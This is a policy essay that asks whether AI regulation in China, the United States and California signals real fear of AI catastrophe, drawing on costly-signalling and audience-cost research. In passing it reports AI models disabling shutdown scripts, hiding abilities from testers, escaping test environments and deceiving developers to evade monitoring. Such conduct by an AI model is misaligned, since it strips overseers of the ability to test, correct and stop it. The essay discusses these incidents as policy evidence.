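China has no general AI law, although the State Council has had one in its legislative plan since 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on the law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. Meanwhile, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issues rules for one technology at a time, usually with other ministries.

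The oldest of these rules created the algorithm registry. It began with policy guidance in 2021 and became binding in 2022 under rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose and rank what people see online. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), a company registers by sending the regulator a description of its algorithm and its own assessment of the security risks. If the filing succeeds, the company receives a number. If it fails to meet the requirements, it can't launch the service. The company must report later changes within 10 to 20 working days. Large models have a separate registration process, which covers their training data, testing and controllability and requires developers to block keywords.

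Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023, covering AI-generated text, images, audio and video. According to *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026), companies must verify who their users are, keep records, assess their systems and identify synthetic material that people could mistake for real.

Seven national authorities issued the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Developers must use lawful training data and keep their models' output consistent with "core socialist values". Article 17 covers services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must also register the model and pass a security assessment before release, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains. Companies file through the local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

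Since 1 September 2025, companies have also had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in its metadata. The CAC issued the labelling rules with the ministries of industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is broader. Its new AI provisions cover ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). None of those is specifically about speech, so regulators could in principle use the law to deal with runaway AI. But the law is worded generally and sets no particular test that a company must pass before releasing a model.

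The most prominent binding rules adopted in 2026 concern AI companions. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that they apply to public services that imitate human personality to provide continuous emotional interaction. The CAC and four other departments issued them in April, and they took effect on 15 July. An earlier draft barred providers from generating content that endangered national security or involved illegal religious activities, obscenity, gambling or violence, according to *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026).

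### What the rules have cost

Most of the known penalties concern labelling. In 2026 the CAC sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also names labelling as a main reason enforcement intensified that year. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reported that the CAC's Shanghai office ran a special campaign in late 2025 to make generative AI companies comply with the rules. A missing label can mislead the public, but it has little to do with whether a model could escape control.

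There seems to be no public figure for total fines, withdrawn products or the average delay before approval. These can't be worked out from the register, because its published entries give only basic facts such as the developer and the algorithm's stated purpose. The number of approvals gives a rough idea of how strict the system is. In January and February 2026, 48 new generative AI services completed their filing and another 46 applications completed a separate registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. At nearly six filings a week, the system evidently approves many services, though the count leaves out companies that gave up or were still waiting.

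Some local governments also pay companies to comply. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan, about $140,000, for each registered algorithm, so taxpayers cover part of the cost of compliance. Pi and colleagues conclude that the registry serves as industrial policy as well as a checkpoint.

China's AI rules burden its companies, which have to prepare assessments, block keywords, label content and wait for permission. A failed filing can keep a product off the market. Whether these burdens are evidence that the government fears AI catastrophe depends on what other benefits it gets from the rules.

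### When another motive is enough

Even a measure that demands a large sacrifice is no evidence of a government's fears if the government had sufficient reason to adopt it anyway. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons had this weakness, because his advisers thought the weapons were useless. China's AI rules have it to a greater degree, because they serve political control, which the Communist Party values highly whether or not its leaders fear AI.

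To take this into account, the separating condition needs one more term besides cost (C), safety (S) and the value of being believed (B). Let M be the value of the measure for some other purpose, such as policing speech, and suppose that fearful and ambitious governments value that purpose equally. The measure separates them when

C − S − M (fearful) < B < C − S − M (ambitious).

If M is large enough, the net cost is negative for both kinds of government. Each would then adopt the measure even if no foreigner ever heard of it. These invented figures compare a filing system for public chatbots with an extension of it to models that companies use only internally:

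| | Filing for public chatbots | Extension to internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 30 | 25 |
| Value for political control | 40 | 0 |
| Value of the safety to a fearful state | 10 | 20 |
| Value of the safety to an ambitious state | 1 | 2 |
| Net cost to a fearful state | −20 | 5 |
| Net cost to an ambitious state | −11 | 23 |

Both governments want the filing system for its own sake. If being believed is worth 10, only the government that fears catastrophe extends the system to internal models. The extension is less burdensome than the original system but is much stronger evidence of fear, because political control does not explain it. A rival should therefore judge each rule in a package separately and look for rules that the package's obvious purpose does not require.

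Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is fearful. If she expects 95 per cent of fearful one-party governments and 90 per cent of ambitious ones to adopt a filing system for chatbots, seeing the system should raise her estimate only to 31 per cent. If she expects 50 per cent of fearful governments but only 5 per cent of ambitious ones to extend it to internal models, seeing the extension should raise her estimate to 81 per cent, and not seeing it should lower her estimate to about 18 per cent.

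China's rules do not extend that far. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the 2023 measures cover services offered to the public but not internal research and use. Under those measures, a laboratory could train a model that could copy itself and run it on its own servers without filing anything with the regulator. The security assessment also depends on whether a service could influence or mobilise the public, so a dangerous capability that did neither would not trigger it. A government mainly worried about losing control of AI would probably have regulated the most capable models first, whether companies offered them to the public or used them internally.

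The binding rules are weak evidence of whether Chinese officials fear AI catastrophe. A Party government that feared catastrophe would censor chatbots too, and it might have regulated speech first because it already had the officials and habits for that work.

China's proposed export controls may also fail to show that it fears AI catastrophe. A draft from October 2026 would restrict transfers of 23 AI technologies, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Chinese companies could lose foreign business, but a government with no fear of AI might well impose the same controls to keep its technology from competitors.

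### The documents that name loss of control

Chinese officials have written bluntly about runaway AI, mostly in non-binding documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 publishes under the CAC's guidance. The first version, published in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second version, published a year later, added that such behaviour might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle.

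According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the 2025 version also recommended keeping final decisions in human hands and installing "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and suggested removing sensitive material from training data.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology outruns their ability to control it. The framework draws on industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke out of test environments into real systems. It calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks. But it also describes promoting AI innovation as the "first priority",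 and lists other countries' export controls on chips and software as a safety risk.

Beijing gave up very little by publishing these passages. An ambitious government that wanted to look responsible, or to shape international rules, could have published them all. The CAC may also have a bureaucratic motive. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help the agency keep its influence over AI policy.

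The documents are somewhat better evidence than a diplomat's speech, because officials have less reason to fake a fear in instructions to their own bureaucracy than in statements meant to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework mainly serves to guide Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released the second version at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where China promoted a different initiative. However, TC260 also published English translations of the first two versions and presented the original as a way to promote agreement among governments.

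Those instructions can become binding. Four months after the first framework, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. The resulting standards that took effect within the next nine months covered the labelling of AI-generated content. The framework had included loss of control since 2024, but work on labelling, which helps the state manage information, moved faster.

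Planned tests show a similar order of priorities. In July 2026 the industry ministry's research centre began recruiting partners to build a safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Loss of control is not one of the six, though some of the 31 specific risks the benchmark will cover may relate to it. In September, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails (CCTV News, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

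The closest thing to a practical rule about losing control of AI is a set of guidelines that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. But a government that only wanted reliable products and fewer hacked computers would ask for much the same.

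Sorting the provisions by how well another motive explains them gives roughly this picture:

| Provision | Status | Another reason to want it |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment of public chatbots | Binding | Censorship and social stability |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Binding | Stopping rumours and fraud |
| Limits on AI companions | Binding | Public morals and emotional dependence |
| Power to interrupt AI agents | Guidelines | Cybersecurity and reliable products |
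| Circuit breakers for extreme situations | Non-binding | The Party's wish to control any powerful system |
| Shared norms for catastrophic risk | Non-binding | Influence over international rules |
| Vigilance about self-improving AI | Non-binding | Few, apart from looking responsible |

Fear of catastrophe best explains the provisions that burden companies least. It seems that all of the binding rules can be explained without it.

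### Scholars who think the concern is real

Some Chinese scholars believe that the worry has nevertheless reached policymakers. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in the 2025 framework. In a Chinese-language commentary quoted by Sheehan and Singer, he wrote that it brought "existential risks" into policy, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the new principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

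Commentaries like Hong's are not independent evidence of what leaders think, and an expert who explains an official document has some interest in calling it important. But Hong was writing in Chinese for readers who did not need to be reassured about Beijing's intentions. President Xi Jinping raised the same theme in July 2026, when he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". His audience was international, so the remark is easier to dismiss as diplomacy.

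Sheehan and Singer suggest that the Party might be sincere because AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control, and the Party has spent decades making sure that no powerful organisation in China does that. If its leaders believe that AI could escape, they have a reason to fear it. That fear would be self-interested, but it would still make China a fearful state in the relevant sense if the government were willing to accept losses because of it. So evidence that Beijing regulates AI to maintain control doesn't rule out fear of catastrophe, and the two motives may be hard to separate even inside the government.

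### State money and open models

A government willing to accept losses should also decline to promote some things, and Beijing promotes AI on a very large scale. Caixin reported in October 2026 that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion) had backed a batch of projects. On 26 November, the National Data Administration published draft rules with 12 measures to help AI companies, including one on the orderly and lawful use of data to train models, according to Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026).

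The government also wants people to use AI as widely as possible. In its AI+ plan of August 2025, the State Council set a target penetration rate for smart devices and AI agents of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that by August 2026 officials had drawn up nearly 200 AI standards and were describing AI as largely integrated into every stage of industry, from research to maintenance.

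Officials can support AI and still have some fear of it. They may think that present systems are safe enough to spread through factories and hospitals, or that China can't risk stopping while American companies carry on. But the sums and targets suggest that any fear has not yet changed the main direction of policy. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

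The Chinese government's general support for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. TC260 acknowledges that users may remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers can't repair every copy. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment.

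Chinese developers defend open release on the reasonable ground that security teams can inspect open models and adapt them to protect computer networks. In July the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to investigate an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work. Open release also adds less danger when stronger closed models already exist. But it wins Chinese companies users around the world, so an ambitious government would support it even if it found none of these arguments persuasive.

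A binding limit on releasing the weights of the most capable models would be a much better signal than the registry. Chinese companies would lose influence abroad, and the limit would do little to help the Party censor at home. Foreign governments could also check compliance easily.

### Stricter than Washington, and for what purpose

Western writers disagree about what China's rules mean. Madeline Carr argues that American debate wrongly treats China as a reluctant latecomer to AI regulation. She says China already has much of what American AI leaders now call for, including evaluation, filing, risk classification and government oversight. She adds that the Chinese assessments perform some of the same functions as the independent evaluators that Anthropic's chief executive wants to place inside AI companies, though the two are not identical. The Trump administration, by contrast, has favoured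 a "minimally burdensome" national approach.

David Cowhig (2026) takes the opposite view in an introduction to Chinese policy texts on his translation blog. He calls talk of an AI doomsday a distraction and says that China's leaders have been thinking about how AI could help build a country guided by Xi's ideology. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* is less dismissive, but finds that Chinese measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, with catastrophic risk a lesser concern. It still regards the measures as important precedents, since a system for checking models before release could later be used to check for other dangers.

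Carr is right that Chinese companies face more extensive duties before they release a product, so Beijing does not simply let its companies race. But her comparison measures how much the rules require, and the sceptics are asking why the government wants them. The sceptics have the stronger case about the motives behind the binding rules. Cowhig goes too far, though, if he means that no one in Beijing takes the danger seriously, because the 2026 framework's passages on shutdown and self-improvement are hard to explain as a way to advance Xi's ideology.

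Foreign governments also have trouble checking what the assessments cover. They can read the regulations and see whether a video carries a label, but the regulator does not publish the detailed filings. If Chinese officials were already asking developers whether a model could copy itself or resist shutdown, outsiders could not learn this from the register.

China's planned AI law could provide clearer evidence that the government fears AI catastrophe. Wang Ruomeng said that the government would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, which could include training and internal use. Requiring a company to stop training a dangerous model, or to let inspectors test it before the company's own staff used it, would slow China's leading developers in their competition with American companies and do little for censorship. The Party could still drop such a law later, and no opposition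 party could punish it for doing so, so rival governments would have to watch whether regulators enforced the law against a company they wanted to succeed.

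## The American executive order on AI of 2023 and its repeal

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required American companies to tell the government about their most powerful AI models, including models they had not yet trained. China's filing rules do not cover untrained models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and there is little sign that this hurt him politically. CSET classes unilateral policy statements as a way of "tying hands", but an executive order seems to bind the government only weakly.

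### What developers had to report

Much of the order dealt with other matters, such as discrimination, privacy and jobs. The rules for developers of powerful models fill about a page of the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed that it intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and could perform tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

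Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, report who held a model's weights, and explain how they protected the runs and weights from attack. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. NIST was to write guidance for these tests, and until it did, companies had to report any they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

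Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the order used computing power to decide who had to report. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A computing cluster had to be reported if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, it would reach the main threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are slower, but any reportable cluster could have produced a reportable model within weeks.

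Biden needed no new law for any of this. He required the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. He used emergency economic powers for a separate set of rules, under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* proposed writing the Defense Production Act reporting requirement into the Commerce Department's regulations on industrial surveys, a step towards making it permanent.

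The order was a fairly weak costly signal even while it was in force. The reporting rules did not let officials stop a training run or delay a release, so a company that had built a model capable of copying itself only had to report it. American developers lost some time and secrecy but kept their lead. An ambitious government with no fear of catastrophe would also have wanted to know who held the most powerful models, whether foreign spies could steal them, and what foreigners were training on American machines. The questions about self-replication and deception are harder to explain without some fear of losing control. But foreign readers could also see in the order's first section that rapid progress in AI "compels the United States to lead".

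American specialists did think about the order in terms of signals. Six weeks after Biden signed it, Daniels (2023) discussed the order in *Costly signaling*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and stressed the importance of clear signals in AI policy.

### The repeal and the partial return

Trump revoked Biden's order along with many others in *Executive Order 14148* (Trump administration, 2025). It opens with complaints about diversity programmes and immigration, so AI was apparently not the main target. A further order, published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025), required the president's advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

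Few people, if any, seem to have punished Trump for the repeal. He had broken no promise of his own, and Biden had not promised any foreign government that the reports would continue, so none could complain of a breach. Trump seems to have thought the repeal was popular. In June 2026 he signed another order on AI, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in which he takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. Leaders don't usually advertise decisions that they expect voters to punish. Some voters may still have minded, but evidently too few to worry the White House.

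The 2026 order also brought part of the old system back in a different form:

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At first, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that the National Security Agency judges to have advanced cyber capabilities |
| What developers do | Report to the government, starting before training | May give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
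| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Dangers that define a covered model | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models share human values, towards protecting AI and computer networks from attack. It warns that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government was willing to use compulsion when it was worried about hacking.

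A change of government gives outsiders a rare chance to see how a different kind of government acts in the same office. The Trump administration professed little fear of runaway AI but still wanted early access to models that could hack. It did not bring back compulsory reports on training runs or on self-replication. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that those reports had been the most informative part of Biden's order, because a successor with other priorities could do without them. The comparison is imperfect, though. Trump may have dropped the reports because he disliked regulation in general, or because Biden had introduced them. A memorandum he signed three days after the June order also requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable".

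### Why a broken promise is supposed to hurt

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) is the main source of the idea that voters hold leaders to their public commitments. Fearon models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts, so an opponent who sees a leader escalate anyway learns that the leader probably means it. The side with the stronger domestic audience is therefore always less likely to give way. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states, because their leaders answer to voters.

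If that reasoning carried over to AI, American limits on American companies would be more believable than Chinese limits on Chinese ones. But the reasoning holds only if the commitment is clear enough for people to notice when a leader breaks it, they care about the breach itself, and the rival knows that they care.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any audience costs in the histories of crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the seizure of American hostages in Iran. Leaders seldom made threats that left them no way out. The Eisenhower administration, for instance, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which left its response almost entirely open. Voters cared more about whether a policy was working than about whether it matched what the leader had said. The authoritarian governments that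 received the threats did not seem to think about American voters in the way the theory requires.

In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public had favoured a hard line before the leader made any threat. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. So a president's promise to restrain AI would probably be binding only if voters already wanted it. A foreign government could then learn as much from American opinion polls as from the promise.

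Historical cases may understate the penalty, however. If leaders avoid bluffing because they expect voters to punish them, historians will have no punishments to find. Experiments avoid this problem by asking people about invented crises. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz found that Americans judged a president who made a threat and backed down more harshly than one who had stayed out. Trager objects in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz showed the penalty exists but did not compare it with the political damage from going to war. A president might sensibly accept some mockery for backing down if a war would hurt his popularity more. Trager's own experiments therefore measured approval after every possible outcome, including war.

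Partisan loyalty does not necessarily protect a leader who backs down. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment from the weeks between Trump's first election and his inauguration, in which Republicans and Democrats punished him equally for making threats and then backing down. If that is right, Trump's supporters would hold him to his own word, but they had no such reason to hold him to a commitment Biden had made.

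Leaders may not tie their hands in the first place. Reiter examined the devices that Schelling and his followers described, including alliance treaties, small garrisons whose deaths would draw a country into war, and leaders who pretend to be mad. He argues that states avoid binding themselves in any of these ways because a government with no way out might have to fight the wrong war. Instead, they make commitments they can get out of and preserve that option.

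A president who restrains AI also fears being stuck with the limits while China pulls ahead. An executive order suits such a president because it looks firm, yet any president can cancel it with a signature. Biden could therefore have sincerely feared AI and still chosen an instrument that was easy to undo, though a statute would have been harder to pass as well as harder to reverse.

### What the other side sees

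Fearon's theory also applies only if the rival understands the politics of the country making the commitment. His leading example was President Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis, but historians have found little sign that Khrushchev thought much about how American voters would react if Kennedy backed down.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this with 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Participants read about an invented Country A, either a democracy or a dictatorship, which objected to an American military base in a neighbouring country. In some versions its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in others the leader made no threat. The researchers then asked whether the people of Country A would approve of how their leader had handled the situation.

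| Effect of making the threat | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the leader's expected approval at home after backing down | 27.1 points | 30.0 points |
| Rise in the share who expected an attack, before the outcome was clear | 21.8 points | 23.7 points |

The participants expected a leader to suffer for an empty threat, but they expected it about equally in both kinds of country. The small differences between the columns could easily be due to chance. This counts against Fearon's claim about democracies, because an advantage that rivals don't perceive can't make a promise more believable to them.

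The experiment made the inconsistency easy to see because participants read about the threat and the retreat within a few minutes. An intelligence analyst would have to judge whether Chinese officials remembered a commitment and were free to object when the leadership dropped it. Professional analysts also know much more about how other governments work. Still, the result gives Washington little reason to assume that Beijing sees American promises as especially binding.

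### Whether anyone would punish a leader for dropping restraint

Almost all of this evidence is about leaders who threaten to use force and then do not, and voters may react differently to a president who drops limits on AI. The closest experiments test how people react to a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Americans disapproved of this in one study, but a later attempt to replicate the result failed. Joining a war is also unpopular because soldiers may die, whether or not the president promised to stay out. Letting a company train a larger model causes no immediate deaths, and many people would expect it to bring jobs or make the country stronger.

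Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary, and a president could say that the limits had only helped China. But voters who fear AI have a selfish reason to defend limits on American laboratories, and might punish a president for lifting them even if they cared nothing for China's trust. Biden's order was a poor test of this, because few people would notice that the Commerce Department had stopped receiving reports about training runs. A more visible limit, such as a halt on new data centres, would probably have more defenders and more opponents.

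Patell and Guest argue that ordinary audience costs would be too small to deter a government from breaking its promise if it thought that powerful AI would bring it overwhelming military or economic strength. They add that a state with such an advantage might also stop caring what other governments thought of it.

Foreign opinion can still impose some penalty before that point. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment that tested whether a country loses credibility by departing from a commitment to peace. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a scenario in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up could count as a breach of the country's earlier commitment, which was to a peaceful rise for China and to military restraint for Japan. All then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments.

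For China, learning of the breach lowered the average rating by 0.40 points, and the share of people inclined to believe its promises fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share of believers fell by 5 percentage points, which could have been chance. The build-up was the same in every version, so the broken commitment lowered the ratings. On other questions, such as whether the United States should work with that government, the effects were weaker and China did no worse than Japan.

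A government that abandons restraint would probably lose the most credibility with the rivals it had been trying to convince. Those rivals would disbelieve its future promises, but only a leader who plans to make such promises has much reason to mind. Trump's advisers in January 2025 were not trying to persuade China that the United States would hold back on AI.

### Party elites and nationalist crowds

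Voters in a one-party state cannot remove its leaders in an election, but those leaders still depend on other powerful people. Takei and colleagues cite research suggesting that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as large as a democracy's. The audience in these states is made up of party officials, generals and other members of the elite, who can punish a leader if they have a motive and can act together. The threat of punishment works as a signal only if foreign governments can also see that it exists.

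The last condition is the most doubtful for AI restraint in China. Security officials might well object if their leaders dropped limits that kept AI under the Party's control. But they would probably object in secret, and an American analyst could not rely on objections she could not observe. Other elites, such as those in charge of industry or the armed forces, might welcome the change.

Chinese citizens can also put pressure on their government. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism, argues that Beijing can show resolve by allowing protests against a foreign country. The protesters may turn on their own leaders if those leaders then give in, which is dangerous for a government that rules without elections. Allowing a protest therefore makes it riskier to back down, while stopping one early suggests a wish to compromise.

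Not all foreigners read these protests as Beijing might like. The Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* compared reactions in 11 countries. Vietnamese respondents tended to dismiss online anger in China as a bluff but took street protests more seriously. Singaporeans gave Chinese nationalism the most weight as a sign of resolve, and Australians were the most sceptical. Chinese nationalism also influences experts' judgments. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, a survey of specialists, American analysts were at first the most confident that China would back down in a hypothetical crisis that the two sides were handling in private. Once the scenario included Chinese public opinion, American, British and Australian analysts were more likely to raise their estimates of China's resolve than analysts from six countries in the region.

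Chinese leaders may have more room to retreat than the crowds suggest. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) surveyed people in China in 2015 about an imaginary conflict with Japan. Respondents were less hostile to a retreat when leaders threatened economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepted mediation by the United Nations, or stressed the economic cost of war. American military threats could make it harder to back down. Quek and Johnston also see evidence that Chinese leaders prefer to keep their options open in a crisis, and Reiter finds much the same elsewhere.

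This pressure all favours confrontation. Nationalists who march against Japan are unlikely to march for slowing Chinese AI companies for the sake of an agreement with Washington. If Beijing dropped a pause and said the Americans had been exploiting it, the same nationalists would probably cheer. The Chinese government could also use its control of the press to avoid any mention of the pause. Audience costs might therefore help China make a threat believable, but do almost nothing to make a promise of restraint believable.

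### When the people who made the promise leave

Theories of costly signalling usually treat a state as one actor whose character stays the same. Patell and Guest call the failure of this assumption the type shift problem. The United States could be fearful when a president announces limits on AI and ambitious after the next election. The first president's signal may have been honest, but it would not show whether the new government is fearful.

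A new administration also escapes most of the penalty for inconsistency. Voters who think less of a president for breaking his word cannot easily blame him for reversing a predecessor's commitment. If he campaigned against the policy, keeping it would make him look inconsistent. The people angriest about the reversal probably voted against him, so he has few of their votes to lose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American party announces limits on AI and has an even chance of losing the next presidential election. It has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the limits if it wins, and its opponents have a 20 per cent chance of keeping them if they win. The limits then have a 55 per cent chance of surviving the election (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2). If the party could make itself certain to keep the limits after a win, the figure would rise only to 60 per cent. If it instead persuaded its opponents,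 so that they too had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the limits, the figure would rise to 90 per cent. The example suggests that a rival government should pay more attention to the opposition's view of a policy than to how solemnly the president promises to keep it.

The anti-satellite pledge of 2022 fits this pattern. It was as easy to cancel as the AI order, but no large industry had a reason to fight it, and Trump has left it in place. Survival alone is poor evidence of fear, since the pledge outlasted the AI order while requiring the United States to give up almost nothing.

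When a party stays in power for decades, its leaders can't blame a predecessor from another party, and a pledge can outlast many American presidents if the leaders still want it. But voters can't remove them for dropping it. Suppose such a party has a 95 per cent chance of remaining in power and, because it has so little to fear from critics, only a 60 per cent chance of keeping its word if it does. If any replacement would be as likely to keep the pledge as the American opposition, at 20 per cent, the pledge has a 58 per cent chance of surviving, hardly better than the American one.

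Other countries can detect a public repeal more easily than a secret violation. China could learn that Biden's order had ended on the day it happened, because American presidents revoke orders in public and Trump was proud to revoke this one. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it, and the Communist Party's unbroken hold on power helped keep the secret. An American government relying on a Chinese promise about AI would have less reason to fear a change of leadership than China would if it relied on an American promise, but more reason to fear that the promise had already been secretly abandoned.

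## Laws that bind AI developers in California, New York and the European Union

A president can cancel an executive order alone, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, but a statute stays in force until a legislature changes it. California, New York and the European Union have passed statutes that require developers of powerful AI models to plan for catastrophes. But none of these statutes limits how powerful a model a company may train, and none comes from the US federal government, whose intentions matter most to the Chinese government.

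### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, archived in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Biden's order had used. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Lawmakers in the state where most leading American developers are based have thus expressed a fear of AI escaping human control in binding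 law, while China's regulators have so far expressed it only in guidelines.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous and what it will do if the model is. Unlike China's rules for public chatbots, SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, and the risk that one of them gets around human oversight. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Companies may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

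These duties place little burden on a developer. Officials can't use the law to stop a training run or delay a release, and each company decides for itself what counts as too dangerous. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, which constrains the company to some extent. But the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest of the large developers.

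The sacrifice seems to have been small. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already adopted and published such frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly made a common practice compulsory and more uniform. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that initial proposals were stronger and included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

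The narrower definition leaves out some events that a government afraid of AI catastrophe would most want to know about. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. If a model broke out of a test and hacked another company without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer might not have to report it.

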